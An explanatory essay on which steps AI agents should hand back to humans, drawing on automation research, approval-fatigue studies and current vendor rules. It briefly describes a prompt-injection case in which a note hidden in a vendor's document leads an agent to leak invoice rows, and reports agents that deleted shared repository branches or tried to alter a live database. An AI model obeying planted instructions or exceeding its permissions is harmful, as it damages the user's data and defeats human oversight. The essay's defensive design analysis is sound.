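# Which steps an AI agent should hand back to a human to perform

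## Steps, phases and who carries them out

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, in software or in the physical world, to complete a task. Some agents operate a web browser or manage a firm's accounts. Others are robots, such as one that feeds someone who cannot lift a spoon, or one that places a row of surgical stitches. An agent can do most of a task but stop before a particular action so that a person can carry it out, and may then continue with the rest. People who design, buy or check agents need to know which actions call for this, and why.

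Handing a step back to a human is easy to confuse with a more familiar safeguard, in which the agent asks for permission and then performs the step itself. It also fits poorly with some definitions of an agent. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on agents built from large language models, defines an autonomous agent as one that completes tasks by perceiving, reasoning and acting "without human intervention", though it argues against building such systems for complex work. A wider definition that allows for human intervention is more useful here, since software that fills in nine fields of a form and leaves the last button to its user has still taken nine actions.

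### Paying an invoice

A phase is a group of consecutive steps with one purpose. Suppose the bookkeeper of a small firm tells an agent to pay a printer's invoice for £1,840. The task has six phases: the agent finds the invoice in the firm's mailbox, checks it against the purchase order, fills in the bank's payment form, confirms that the account belongs to the printer, authorises the payment and files the record.

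A step is one action, or a short run of actions, with a single effect. Typing an eight-digit account number takes eight keystrokes but is one step, because its only effect is to fill in a field. Finding the invoice is a phase that takes several steps (searching the mailbox, opening a message, downloading the attachment). Authorising the payment is a phase that may take only one step, pressing a button.

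Counting steps by their effects rather than by clicks helps when writing a rule. "A person makes the payment" could mean that the bookkeeper fills in the whole form, or that she only presses the button at the end. She can delete everything the agent typed without changing anything outside the browser, but pressing the button moves money. If the bank offers a single button that both saves a new payee and sends the payment, the agent can't save the payee and leave the payment to her, so a rule about payments has to cover both effects of that button.

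A reserved step is one that a rule assigns to a person, no matter how capable or confident the agent is. An agent that hands back steps only when it is unsure therefore has no reserved steps.

### Four functions inside a step

The question of who carries out a step can be split into several, one for each function involved. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) divides the control of a machine or process into four functions: monitoring its state, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it (called "executing" from here on). The International Electrotechnical Commission uses almost the same four for medical electrical equipment. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022), the commission's guidance, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, describes a device's autonomy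 by whether it generates, selects, executes and monitors an option. Researchers also grade surgical robots as wholes, from no autonomy to full autonomy.

At the payment step, generating means working out what the firm could do: pay today, pay on the due date, or hold the money and query the bill. Selecting means settling on one of these. Executing is pressing the button, with whatever security code the bank demands, and monitoring is watching to see that the money arrives where it should. Designers can divide the four in many ways, of which these are the ones that matter most:

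| Arrangement | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Approval | Agent | Person | Agent | Agent, person or both |
| Handing back | Agent, person or both | Person | Person | Agent, person or both |
| Manual work | Person | Person | Person | Person |

In approval, a person permits a step and the agent executes it. The person still selects, even if only between yes and no. The bookkeeper can also give permission in her original request ("pay it if it matches the order"). This is pre-approval, because she has selected early and the agent need not ask again. When the agent hands a step back, the person executes it. She will nearly always select as well, since she can decline to act, but the definition does not depend on how carefully she decides. A bookkeeper who presses the button on whatever the agent has prepared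 has still carried out the step. Vendors of software agents sort actions into tiers that draw on both arrangements, so it is worth checking who executes the step in each tier.

Kaber and Endsley's scheme shows how little attention handing back has received as a separate pattern. They arranged the four functions into ten levels of automation, from manual control to full automation. Approval appears, for example, at the level they call "rigid system", where the computer generates the options, the person selects one and the computer executes it. The person executes alone only at the manual level, where she also does everything else. No level has the computer prepare and propose an action that the person alone carries out. The scheme can cover handing back if the level changes from step to step, so that the agent works at a high level of automation for most of the invoice and at a low one for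 the payment.

Kaber (1999), in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a project report for NASA, applied the scheme to the automatic flight systems of the MD-11 airliner. The project team sorted the flight-control functions into the four kinds, then noted whether the pilot or the computer performed them in each autopilot mode. Most modes had modest autonomy and often helped the pilots only with execution. The crew planned and chose, and the computer moved the controls. An invoice agent whose payment step is reserved for a human divides the work the opposite way, since the agent plans, checks and proposes, and the human makes the payment.

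Some experimental evidence suggests that execution differs from the other functions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment in which thirty university students used different levels of automation to clear coloured boxes from a display before the boxes reached a deadline at its centre. In half of the ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, for a minute each, and the students had to work by hand. They gained most when the computer took over execution, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, those it had removed from execution recovered worse. The task was very different from filling in a bank form, and the finding concerns people who must suddenly resume continuous work, so it gives little support to the idea that pressing one button a week keeps a bookkeeper in practice.

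### Neighbours of handing back

Several other events put a person in the middle of an agent's task. Zou and colleagues distinguish three things people do for agents: supply information and clarification, give feedback on output, and take control in high-stakes or sensitive situations. Only the last can be a hand-back, and whether it is depends on how the person came to take control.

If two purchase orders match the printer's invoice, the agent may ask the bookkeeper which one applies. Her answer supplies missing information, and the agent still carries out every step itself. If the invoice looks forged and the agent declines to prepare the payment, it is refusing, not asking her to submit the payment in its place. An agent that suspected fraud but set up the form and left the final click to her would not have refused.

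The bookkeeper may also see the wrong amount on the screen and take the keyboard without being asked. A takeover is the period in which a person operates the browser, machine or robot directly, and it can follow either a hand-back or an uninvited intervention like this one. The two look the same in a log that records only who was typing, but they are very different evidence about the agent, because it stopped on its own only in the hand-back.

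A robot may also hand work back because it gets stuck. Nagy and Haidegger describe how a surgical robot with a higher degree of autonomy would have to recognise an unexpected event and either deal with it or send the surgeon a handover request. Such requests do hand work back to the surgeon, but they arise from the robot's limits, so a better robot would send fewer of them. They differ from reserved steps, which stay with the surgeon even after the robot has learned to do them well.

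### How engineers have divided the work

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Fitts (1951), ten American psychologists tried to decide which parts of air traffic control should go to people and which to machines. Their answer became known as Fitts's list. They judged that people were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. The natural way to use such a list is to give each function to whichever performs it better.

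The group included a warning with its list that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build. Software now recognises patterns and draws general rules from data, so fewer abilities belong in the list's human column. Anyone who divides work only by who is better at each task has to divide it again each time the machines improve. The list therefore cannot by itself support a rule that holds no matter how capable the agent becomes.

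A less famous passage of the same work comes closer to the idea of a reserved step. Fitts's group described four possible futures for the air traffic controller: the system could run without people, a person could watch an automatic system and step in when it failed, a person could "routinely perform certain critical functions" while machines did most of the work, or people could do most of the critical tasks with better equipment. The group was thinking mainly of mental functions, such as planning and decision making, more than the physical act of issuing an instruction. They were especially critical of the watching role, because people grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and someone who has lost track of the traffic cannot sensibly take charge of it in an emergency. They thought machines should generally monitor people instead, for instance through equipment that makes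 it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

By the 1970s, people and computers could divide a job into smaller parts. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and described ten levels, from human control to a computer that acts entirely on its own judgement. The border between handing a step back and asking for approval falls almost exactly between the fourth and fifth levels. At the fourth, the computer selects an action and the person may or may not do it; at the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. These levels are adjacent, but the difference between them is not necessarily slight, because the scale gives only the order of the levels and not the distance between them.

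A single automation level for a whole system also hides differences between its functions. An agent can be excellent at reading invoices and still be unfit to send money. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore had designers choose a level separately for each of four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. This division differs slightly from Kaber and Endsley's because it splits the handling of information in two and puts generating and selecting options together under deciding. For the invoice, it would allow a high level for every function except carrying out the payment. Their criteria for choosing a level include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences would be if it went wrong. They also rejected the assumption,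 behind a simple reading of Fitts's list, that a machine can take over a function without changing the human part of the job. They argued that automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work. After a hand-back, for example, the bookkeeper who used to fill in the form has to work out what somebody else put in it.

Shneiderman (2020) went further by treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that more automation need not mean less control. He wants designers to aim high on both. One way to try is to automate heavily up to a certain step and reserve that step for a person, who has full control of it. Whether that control is real depends on her readiness, meaning whether she has the attention, information, skill and time to perform the step well.

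None of these schemes settles which steps to reserve. Those who want a person to perform a step usually give one of four grounds: nobody can undo it, an error would cause serious loss, it involves touching a person, or someone must answer for it in law. Three of these apply to the printer's payment. The bank may be unable to recall the money, £1,840 is a lot for a small firm to lose, and, as Zou and colleagues observe, existing law does not hold agents themselves formally accountable. Touch becomes relevant with robots. Each ground is a reason for care, but requiring a person's approval is also a form of care, and it already leaves the choice to a human. A ground justifies reserving a step only if it is also a reason for the person to carry out the step.

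## What performing a step adds to approving it

Three premises support having the bookkeeper press the payment button herself instead of letting the agent press it once she agrees. First, people often approve actions without checking them. Second, a person who performs a step has to look at the situation and decide to act. Third, an agent that is unable to perform a step cannot do so by mistake or because someone hid an instruction in a page it reads.

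Careless approval would not be enough on its own to favour performance, because people may perform steps just as carelessly.

### How closely people check what they approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). High acceptance alone proves little, because a perfectly careful user would accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they do object to some things, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

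A better test plants a bad request and counts how many people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did after fifty or more prompts. This decline in attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Developers guarding their own files probably do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

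Evidence from ordinary use supports this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the rest. This suggests that warnings may not fix the problem, although heavy users may simply hear about more incidents and also approve more prompts without reading them closely.

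Users can approve a harmful step even when they read the prompt carefully, because the prompt may leave out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for instance, permits whatever code that script contains.

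People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system's recommendations instead of seeking evidence oneself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective in a way the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases after running generic checks that could not have exposed them.

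OpenAI reported a much better result for Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) lists 13 errors from a run of 100 typical tasks without safeguards. Five were hard to reverse or possibly serious, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI says that having the agent ask before it finalises an action cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

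On 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, but the card describes no test in which users had to catch a mistaken action at the prompt. If users also see 92% of Operator's mistakes before those mistakes take effect, they have to stop about 98% of the ones they see to cut the risk by 90%.

No measured group of users comes close to that. These groups include Anthropic's testers and 80 volunteers from a study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The volunteers judged an office agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. The table shows each group's refusal rate multiplied by 92%.

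| Group of users | Bad requests refused | Implied cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 13% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | 41% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | 76% | 70% |
| Needed to match OpenAI's figure | 98% | 90% |

The calculation is rough because it treats all mistakes as equally serious and equally easy to spot. A person who ordered supper will notice the wrong dish more easily than a programmer will notice a dangerous command, so Operator's users may well have done better than every group in the table. Still, the 90% is best read as what confirmations could achieve if users were nearly perfect.

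The volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many that were presumably harmless. The spread between the groups suggests that how carefully people approve requests depends heavily on how often an agent asks, how often the answer should be no, and what the prompt shows.

None of this is yet a reason to have a person perform a step rather than approve it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and the testers caught only six that the checker let through. The company concluded that software should review most actions, not that users should carry out more of them.

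### Whether performing a step engages the person

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. Psychologists measure it directly, by asking people how much they caused an outcome, or indirectly, by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to judge this interval shorter when they acted voluntarily than when something else moved their hand. This effect is called intentional binding, and a shorter estimate is supposed to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

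In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervise a simulated aircraft. Changing course when another aircraft blocked the route required choosing a new heading, dialling it in and pressing a button to engage it. Participants did all three at the lowest level of automation. At higher levels, the computer took over first the choice, then the dialling, and finally the button. With each increase in automation, participants estimated longer intervals and gave themselves less credit for the manoeuvre.

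The third of these levels closely matches a bookkeeper who presses "pay" on a form that an agent has completed. Participants who only pressed the button felt more like the cause than those who just watched, but less than those who had also dialled in the heading or chosen it. The experiment had no separate approval condition, and it is hard to say how pressing the button differs from approval, since a person who agrees to the computer's heading by clicking "yes" also presses a button.

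Another experiment compared the same action done by choice and under orders. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested volunteers in pairs. One could earn money by pressing a key that took money from the other or, in some pairs, gave the other a painful electric shock. In one condition the volunteers chose freely, and in the other an experimenter told them each time which key to press. On average, they estimated the interval between the key press and a tone at 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 under orders. In a follow-up with shocks, volunteers put their own responsibility at 87% when they chose and 35% when they obeyed. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* also reports longer interval estimates under orders, among participants who never swapped places with the victim.

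An AI agent that suggests what to do is much less forceful than an experimenter standing beside the user, so its user should lose less of the sense of agency than these volunteers did. But the result suggests that performing an action with one's own hand is not enough to preserve that sense.

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) examines what happens when one person chooses and another acts. In its first experiment, women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. They estimated the interval at 477 milliseconds when they ordered another participant to act, and at 437 when they chose and pressed the key themselves. They reported high responsibility in both roles (81.5% and 89%), with no significant difference.

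Acting in person changed how the action felt, but did not reliably make participants give fewer shocks. In that experiment, they ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave themselves (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In a second experiment, where commanders sent their orders by pressing a key, participants ordered fewer shocks than they gave themselves (31.3 against 36.3).

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) put a computer in the subordinate role in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. Participants showed no intuitive sense of agency over the final outcome of an instruction, but on reflection they judged that they had caused it if the instruction was specific and the outcome was meaningful to them. Approving a specific action ("send £1,840 to this account") may therefore be enough for a person to accept that she caused the payment.

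There are two reasons to be cautious about this research. First, *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the shortening of intervals also appears when nobody intended the action, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* describes research that ties it to causation instead of intention. The ratings of responsibility avoid this criticism, but people may adjust them to look good. Second, these experiments did not test whether people who felt more in control also noticed more errors. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a weakened sense of agency as one proposed cause of operators' poor performance when automation fails, but Berberian and colleagues left the link with performance to later work. Performing some steps plausibly requires a person to look at the situation, but these experiments do not establish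 this.

The best behavioural evidence for performance concerns honesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 people according to the die rolls they reported, one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six, over ten rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

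- by stating what it should report for each face of the die,
- by picking a set of example reports for it to learn from, or
- by setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves. The share fell to about 75% when they delegated using explicit rules, 50% with example data and 15% with the dial. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures.

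The researchers argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to tell it. Approval could remove much of that vagueness, because a prompt asking whether to report a six for a roll of three would clearly show the user the lie. Köbis and colleagues had no group that approved reports one by one. But the people who wrote explicit rules had also spelled out exactly what the machine should say, and they were still about 20 points less honest than those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected this result, which suggests that having to tell the lie themselves deters people even when the alternative leaves little doubt that the report will be false.

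That is a reason to have a human perform steps in which a person vouches for something, such as declaring income or claiming expenses. The experiment provides no evidence about accidental errors, because every participant could see the true roll.

### What an agent without access cannot do

Almost by definition, an agent cannot misuse a step it cannot take. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes further than its user wanted, it makes an honest mistake, it has a harmful goal of its own, or it follows a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in a file or web page the agent reads. In the company's own incidents, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. Whatever the cause, neither agent could have done this without access to the repository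 or the database.

The concern still applies to more capable agents. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. A DeepSeek model always received the page containing the fact that made an action harmful, but it still confirmed the action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved a great deal, but more in some models than others. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automatic checker switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its equivalent checker. Removing the agent's access protects the step whichever model the user runs.

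If software outside the model enforces an approval requirement, that requirement can also hold the agent back, so having a person perform the step adds less than it seems to. The advantage is clearest where the agent itself decides when to ask, as Operator did. Operator's recall of 92% means that it went ahead without asking in 8% of the cases that called for confirmation. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the agent may execute a different action from the one a person approved, which can't happen when the person performs the step, for example by pressing the bank's own button.

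However, handing back the last step does not protect the steps before it. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that may send an outside auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv and then ask to send that file. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary. If the agent handed the sending back, the bookkeeper could attach report.csv herself and leak the same rows. The attack would then have depended on her action as well as the agent's, but she would have had no more warning than if she had only been asked to approve the sending.

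### Four ways to perform a step

How much a person gains by performing a step depends on how much of it the agent has already settled.

Suppose the agent completes the bank's payment form and the bookkeeper presses the button. This has two benefits over approval. The agent cannot pay without her, and the bank's page shows her the account number that will receive the money, so she does not have to trust the agent's description of it. Otherwise, pressing the button is the same as approving the payment. She can do either without reading, and a wrong account number will then go through.

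Suppose the bank makes her type "I have checked these details with the supplier", and the agent tells her what to write. Copying the sentence takes longer than clicking, and she can hardly avoid reading it. But the agent chose the words, and she can copy them without phoning the supplier. An attacker who controls what the agent reads could also control what it dictates. This may be worse than a plain approval, because others may later hold her to a statement made in her name that she didn't compose. If the bank instead asked her to write in her own words whom she called and when, she would find it much harder to answer without making the call.

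Typing a name to confirm a deletion can catch an agent's mistake if the name comes from an independent source. Suppose an agent is clearing old databases from a server, and the programmer must type the name of each one before it is deleted. If the screen shows the name beside the box, she copies it, and the exercise only slows her down. If she has to supply it from memory or her own notes, and the software compares it with the agent's target, a mismatch stops an agent that has mistaken the live database for the test copy. It hardly matters whether she or the agent triggers the deletion afterwards. The check covers only the target, so she may still delete the right database for a bad reason. The experiments above do not test typed names, so their results don't provide a catch rate for this check.

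A bookkeeper who performs the whole step unaided keeps every benefit claimed for performing it. She logs in to the bank, enters the account number and amount from the invoice, and pays. She has to look at the invoice to fill in the form, and the agent can't enter anything wrong because it doesn't touch the form. The agent's mistakes can still affect the payment if it chose which invoice to show her, and a good forgery may fool her as easily as it fools the agent. She also loses the agent's help when she might need it. One remedy is to have the agent compare her completed form with the purchase order before she pays. Fitts's group preferred this arrangement, in which the machine checks the person, for air traffic control.

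### Rote work, slips and better approvals

Critics of reserving steps for humans can fairly object that performing a step becomes routine too. Someone who pays forty invoices in an afternoon will soon type account numbers without wondering whether the firm owes the money. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about their everyday use of AI described staying busy prompting and approving without thinking about the content of its work. If attention fades during repeated approvals, it probably fades during repeated payments too.

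Part of the apparent advantage of reserved steps may be that they are rare. A payment that the bookkeeper makes once a week gets more attention than the hundredth approval prompt of the day, but so would an approval that came up once a week. Reserving many steps would remove this part of the advantage.

A careless approver lets the agent's mistakes through, but a person who performs the step can also add new ones, such as mistyping an account number the agent had right. Whether a person should perform the step rather than approve it depends on who makes mistakes more often and how serious a mistake would be.

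The most serious alternative to having a human perform a step is a better approval prompt. Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. The ordinary prompt briefly described the next action. The second design added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them into one statement of what the action would do. Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with the ordinary prompt, 43% with the second design, 33% with the third and 24% with the fourth.

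Along with these gains, the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 with the last design, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Rearranging the same facts accounted for about eight points, with an uncertainty interval from a 20-point improvement to a four-point worsening. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers using either of the two fullest designs approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Clearer displays can also raise false confidence. Hossain and colleagues note that this happened in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people verify the work of an agent that uses a computer, with the interface that helped people find errors faster.

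No group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment performed the action itself, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so would have worked better than the best approval design. It does show that an ordinary prompt is too weak a baseline. A good approval screen can restate what the user asked for, show the real payee, and require her to type the account number from her own records. Performing the step still has two advantages over such a screen. The agent never holds the means to pay, so a fault in the approval software cannot cause a payment. A person also seems less willing to make a false statement when she has to make it herself. If the only worry is that people click without reading, a better prompt or an automatic checker will often help more than having them perform the step.

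## The steps that today's software agents leave to the user

Companies that sell agents differ on which steps a person should keep. Most of their rules require the user to approve a step, and few require the user to perform one.

### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI sorts risky actions into three tiers in its guidance for developers of computer-using agents, which operate a browser or desktop through the screen.

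In the strictest tier, the user must take over. This tier covers only the final step of changing a password and bypassing a safety barrier in a browser or website. OpenAI's examples of a barrier are a paywall and an HTTPS warning, which a browser shows when it can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure.

In the middle tier, the agent must ask for approval immediately before it deletes data, confirms a financial transaction, sends or posts anything as the user, solves a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software), runs newly downloaded software, changes account permissions, or takes a medical-care action. The bookkeeper cannot give this approval in advance. Even if she tells the agent to pay the printer's invoice "if it matches the order", it must ask her again before it pays.

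In the loosest tier, the agent can rely on explicit permission in the original request to log in to a site the user asked it to visit, upload or rename files, accept a browser's permission prompts, or pass an age check. If that permission is missing or unclear, the agent has to ask.

The user performs only two of the 19 kinds of action in the three tiers. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on approval, despite the evidence that people often approve harmful requests.

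Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. A website's "are you sure?" warning belongs to the loosest tier and an HTTPS warning to the strictest, so the developer has to decide which pop-ups are safety barriers. The computer's password appears in the middle tier, among system settings, although changing a password is also one of the two steps handed back to the user. The age check is also questionable. Köbis and colleagues found that people were less honest when a machine reported for them, which is an argument for having users state their own age.

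### Working up to the point of risk

OpenAI tells developers that an agent should do whatever work it safely can before asking for confirmation, then pause immediately before the next risky action. Google's *Computer use*, the guide to building such agents on its Gemini models, contains a template with almost the same rule. An agent asked to send money opens the payment page, enters the recipient and the amount, and stops before it clicks "Send".

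An agent can make a more specific request if it waits until just before it acts. Before it has opened the printer's invoice, it can only ask the bookkeeper whether it may pay a bill, but once it has filled in the form, it can ask whether to send £1,840 to a particular account. OpenAI also wants the request to explain the risk. It lets the agent combine several imminent, well-defined actions into one confirmation, as long as the agent doesn't add unclear future steps, and having fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue. But a finished form may be harder to refuse than a proposal, because refusing it throws away work.

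An agent can disclose sensitive data before it submits a form. OpenAI counts typing such data into a form, or opening a link that contains it, as transmitting it, and a web page can record what is typed before anyone presses "submit". An agent that buys printer paper with the firm's card may therefore have to stop twice, once before typing the card number and once before placing the order, unless the bookkeeper's request already gave specific consent to that use of the card.

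### Rules from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, lets users approve each action, have Claude screen its own actions for safety, or skip approvals. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists two groups of actions that are restricted in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations, enter potentially sensitive information into a website, or permanently delete anything. It may not make purchases or other financial transactions, create accounts, handle sensitive card or identity data, execute trades, or modify system files, even with the user's permission.

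The second list also forbids Claude to give investment advice or follow instructions it finds in emails and web pages. Unlike a purchase, which the user can sensibly make instead, these actions don't need to be handed to the user. For example, nobody needs to follow a stranger's instruction hidden in an email.

Google's scheme combines a safety system with rules that each developer can change. The safety system marks every action the model proposes as allowed, needing confirmation, or blocked. Its seven policy categories cover payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files, privacy choices, and legal agreements. According to Google's description, the user must take over in only one category, privacy choices, which covers cookie banners and privacy prompts.

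Developers can switch off some of these categories. In one of Google's examples, a developer disables the policy on changing data so that an agent can archive old logs. The same Gemini model may therefore stop before deleting data in one product but not in another. A buyer has to ask the product's developer what the agent will do.

Google's template is also unclear about who performs some steps. It tells the agent never to attempt a CAPTCHA "even if you are capable", which suggests that the step is reserved for the user, but then tells it to ask the user to confirm "before performing these actions". An agent that follows the second instruction may solve the CAPTCHA once the user agrees. The template's instructions on terms of service have the same problem. A developer who wants the agent to hand the step back can add a function that Google calls "yield_to_user", which lets the agent return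 control and give its reason.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, has a preview of human supervision that doesn't include a list of risky actions. When the agent needs confirmation or information, it emails a designated reviewer, who answers yes or no or types in what is missing but doesn't carry out the step. If nobody answers in time, the run stops. The reviewer may be doing something else when the email arrives, so she has to open the linked record of the agent's activity to see what she is agreeing to.

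### Barred steps and handed-back steps

An agent that is barred from a step hands it back only if it stops at a point where the person can carry on. Claude in Chrome, for example, is banned from making purchases. It could follow that rule by filling a basket and leaving the user at the checkout, where she can easily finish the purchase because Claude works in her own browser. It could also follow the rule by declining the whole errand, which protects her equally well from a mistaken purchase but leaves her to do all the shopping herself.

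In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described an agent that used a browser on a remote computer and could neither sign in to websites nor complete payments. If a site required either, the task stopped, and ChatGPT could return the page for the user to review. The user would probably have had to start again in their own browser.

By November, OpenAI had the user sign in partway through the task. The agent pauses while the user enters a username and password in a secure form, then resumes with access to the account. The password goes directly to the remote browser, and the model cannot see it. Before the user enters anything, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing.

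Even if an agent stops at the right place, it has not handed back the step unless the user can reach the controls. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the agent asking the reviewer to take over when the reviewer could not, in some cases because the interface had frozen.

### How the line has moved

When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, the agent left more steps to the user than OpenAI's guidance for developers does now. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. During this "takeover mode", Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user entered. It asked for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and it refused banking transactions.

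Operator also had a watch mode for especially sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. The user had to monitor the agent while it carried out the steps, a role that Fitts's group thought people performed badly. OpenAI said at the time that the agent paused automatically if the user became inactive or left the page. This could establish that she was at the page, but not that she was paying attention.

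OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes Operator's successor, now withdrawn, which also stopped for the user to log in and required her supervision on certain sites. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the agent pauses on some sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. The cloud browser, by contrast, can continue after the user has closed her computer, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

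OpenAI's current rules for developers let an agent log in with pre-approval and solve a CAPTCHA after approval. Operator handed both steps to the user. In OpenAI's own cloud browser, the user still types the password. At least for logins, OpenAI has therefore loosened its guidance to developers more than its own product.

BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reported that the first version of Anthropic's Chrome agent, a limited pilot in August 2025, could make purchases if a person confirmed them but could not open financial websites. Claude now may not buy anything, but Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome Safely* says that it can open financial sites with the user's permission.

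Anthropic changed its rule on permanent deletion more recently. In August 2026, it still listed emptying the trash and deleting emails, files or messages among the things Claude could never do, but by November Claude needed only explicit permission to do them. Deleted files had not become easier to recover, so irreversibility cannot explain the change. Anthropic may have become more confident in Claude or its safeguards, or users may have complained about having to delete things themselves. If greater confidence was the reason, deletion had never been a reserved step in the strict sense.

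### Which grounds explain the placements

The table compares the current rules for six common actions. It omits Microsoft, which names no actions.

| Action | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Ground that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a password | User performs the final step | No specific rule | No specific rule | Costly error |
| Paying | Approval | Never allowed | Approval | Costly error, hard to undo |
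| Deleting data permanently | Approval | Explicit permission | Covered by a policy that developers can disable | Cannot be undone |
| Sending a message | Approval | Depends on the user's chosen mode | Approval | Cannot be undone |
| Solving a CAPTCHA | Approval | Never allowed | Unclear who performs it | None |
| Logging in | Pre-approval can be enough | Explicit permission to enter sensitive data | Approval | None, except for exposing the password |

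Vendors rarely explain individual placements, so the last column is mostly inference. OpenAI gave only general reasons when it released Operator, saying it had sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could cause and how easily someone could reverse the result. Those criteria explain why payments, deletions and messages need some safeguard, but not which one. For example, OpenAI requires approval for the payment and a hand-back for the password, even though a bank may be unable to recover the printer's £1,840 and most websites let a user reset her password in minutes.

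The password rule makes more sense if the worry is losing control of an account. An attacker who takes over the agent could set a new password and lock the owner out of the account and everything connected to it. Handing back the final step prevents this only if the user also chooses and types the new password. If the agent has already typed the attacker's password and the user just presses "save", the user is still locked out.

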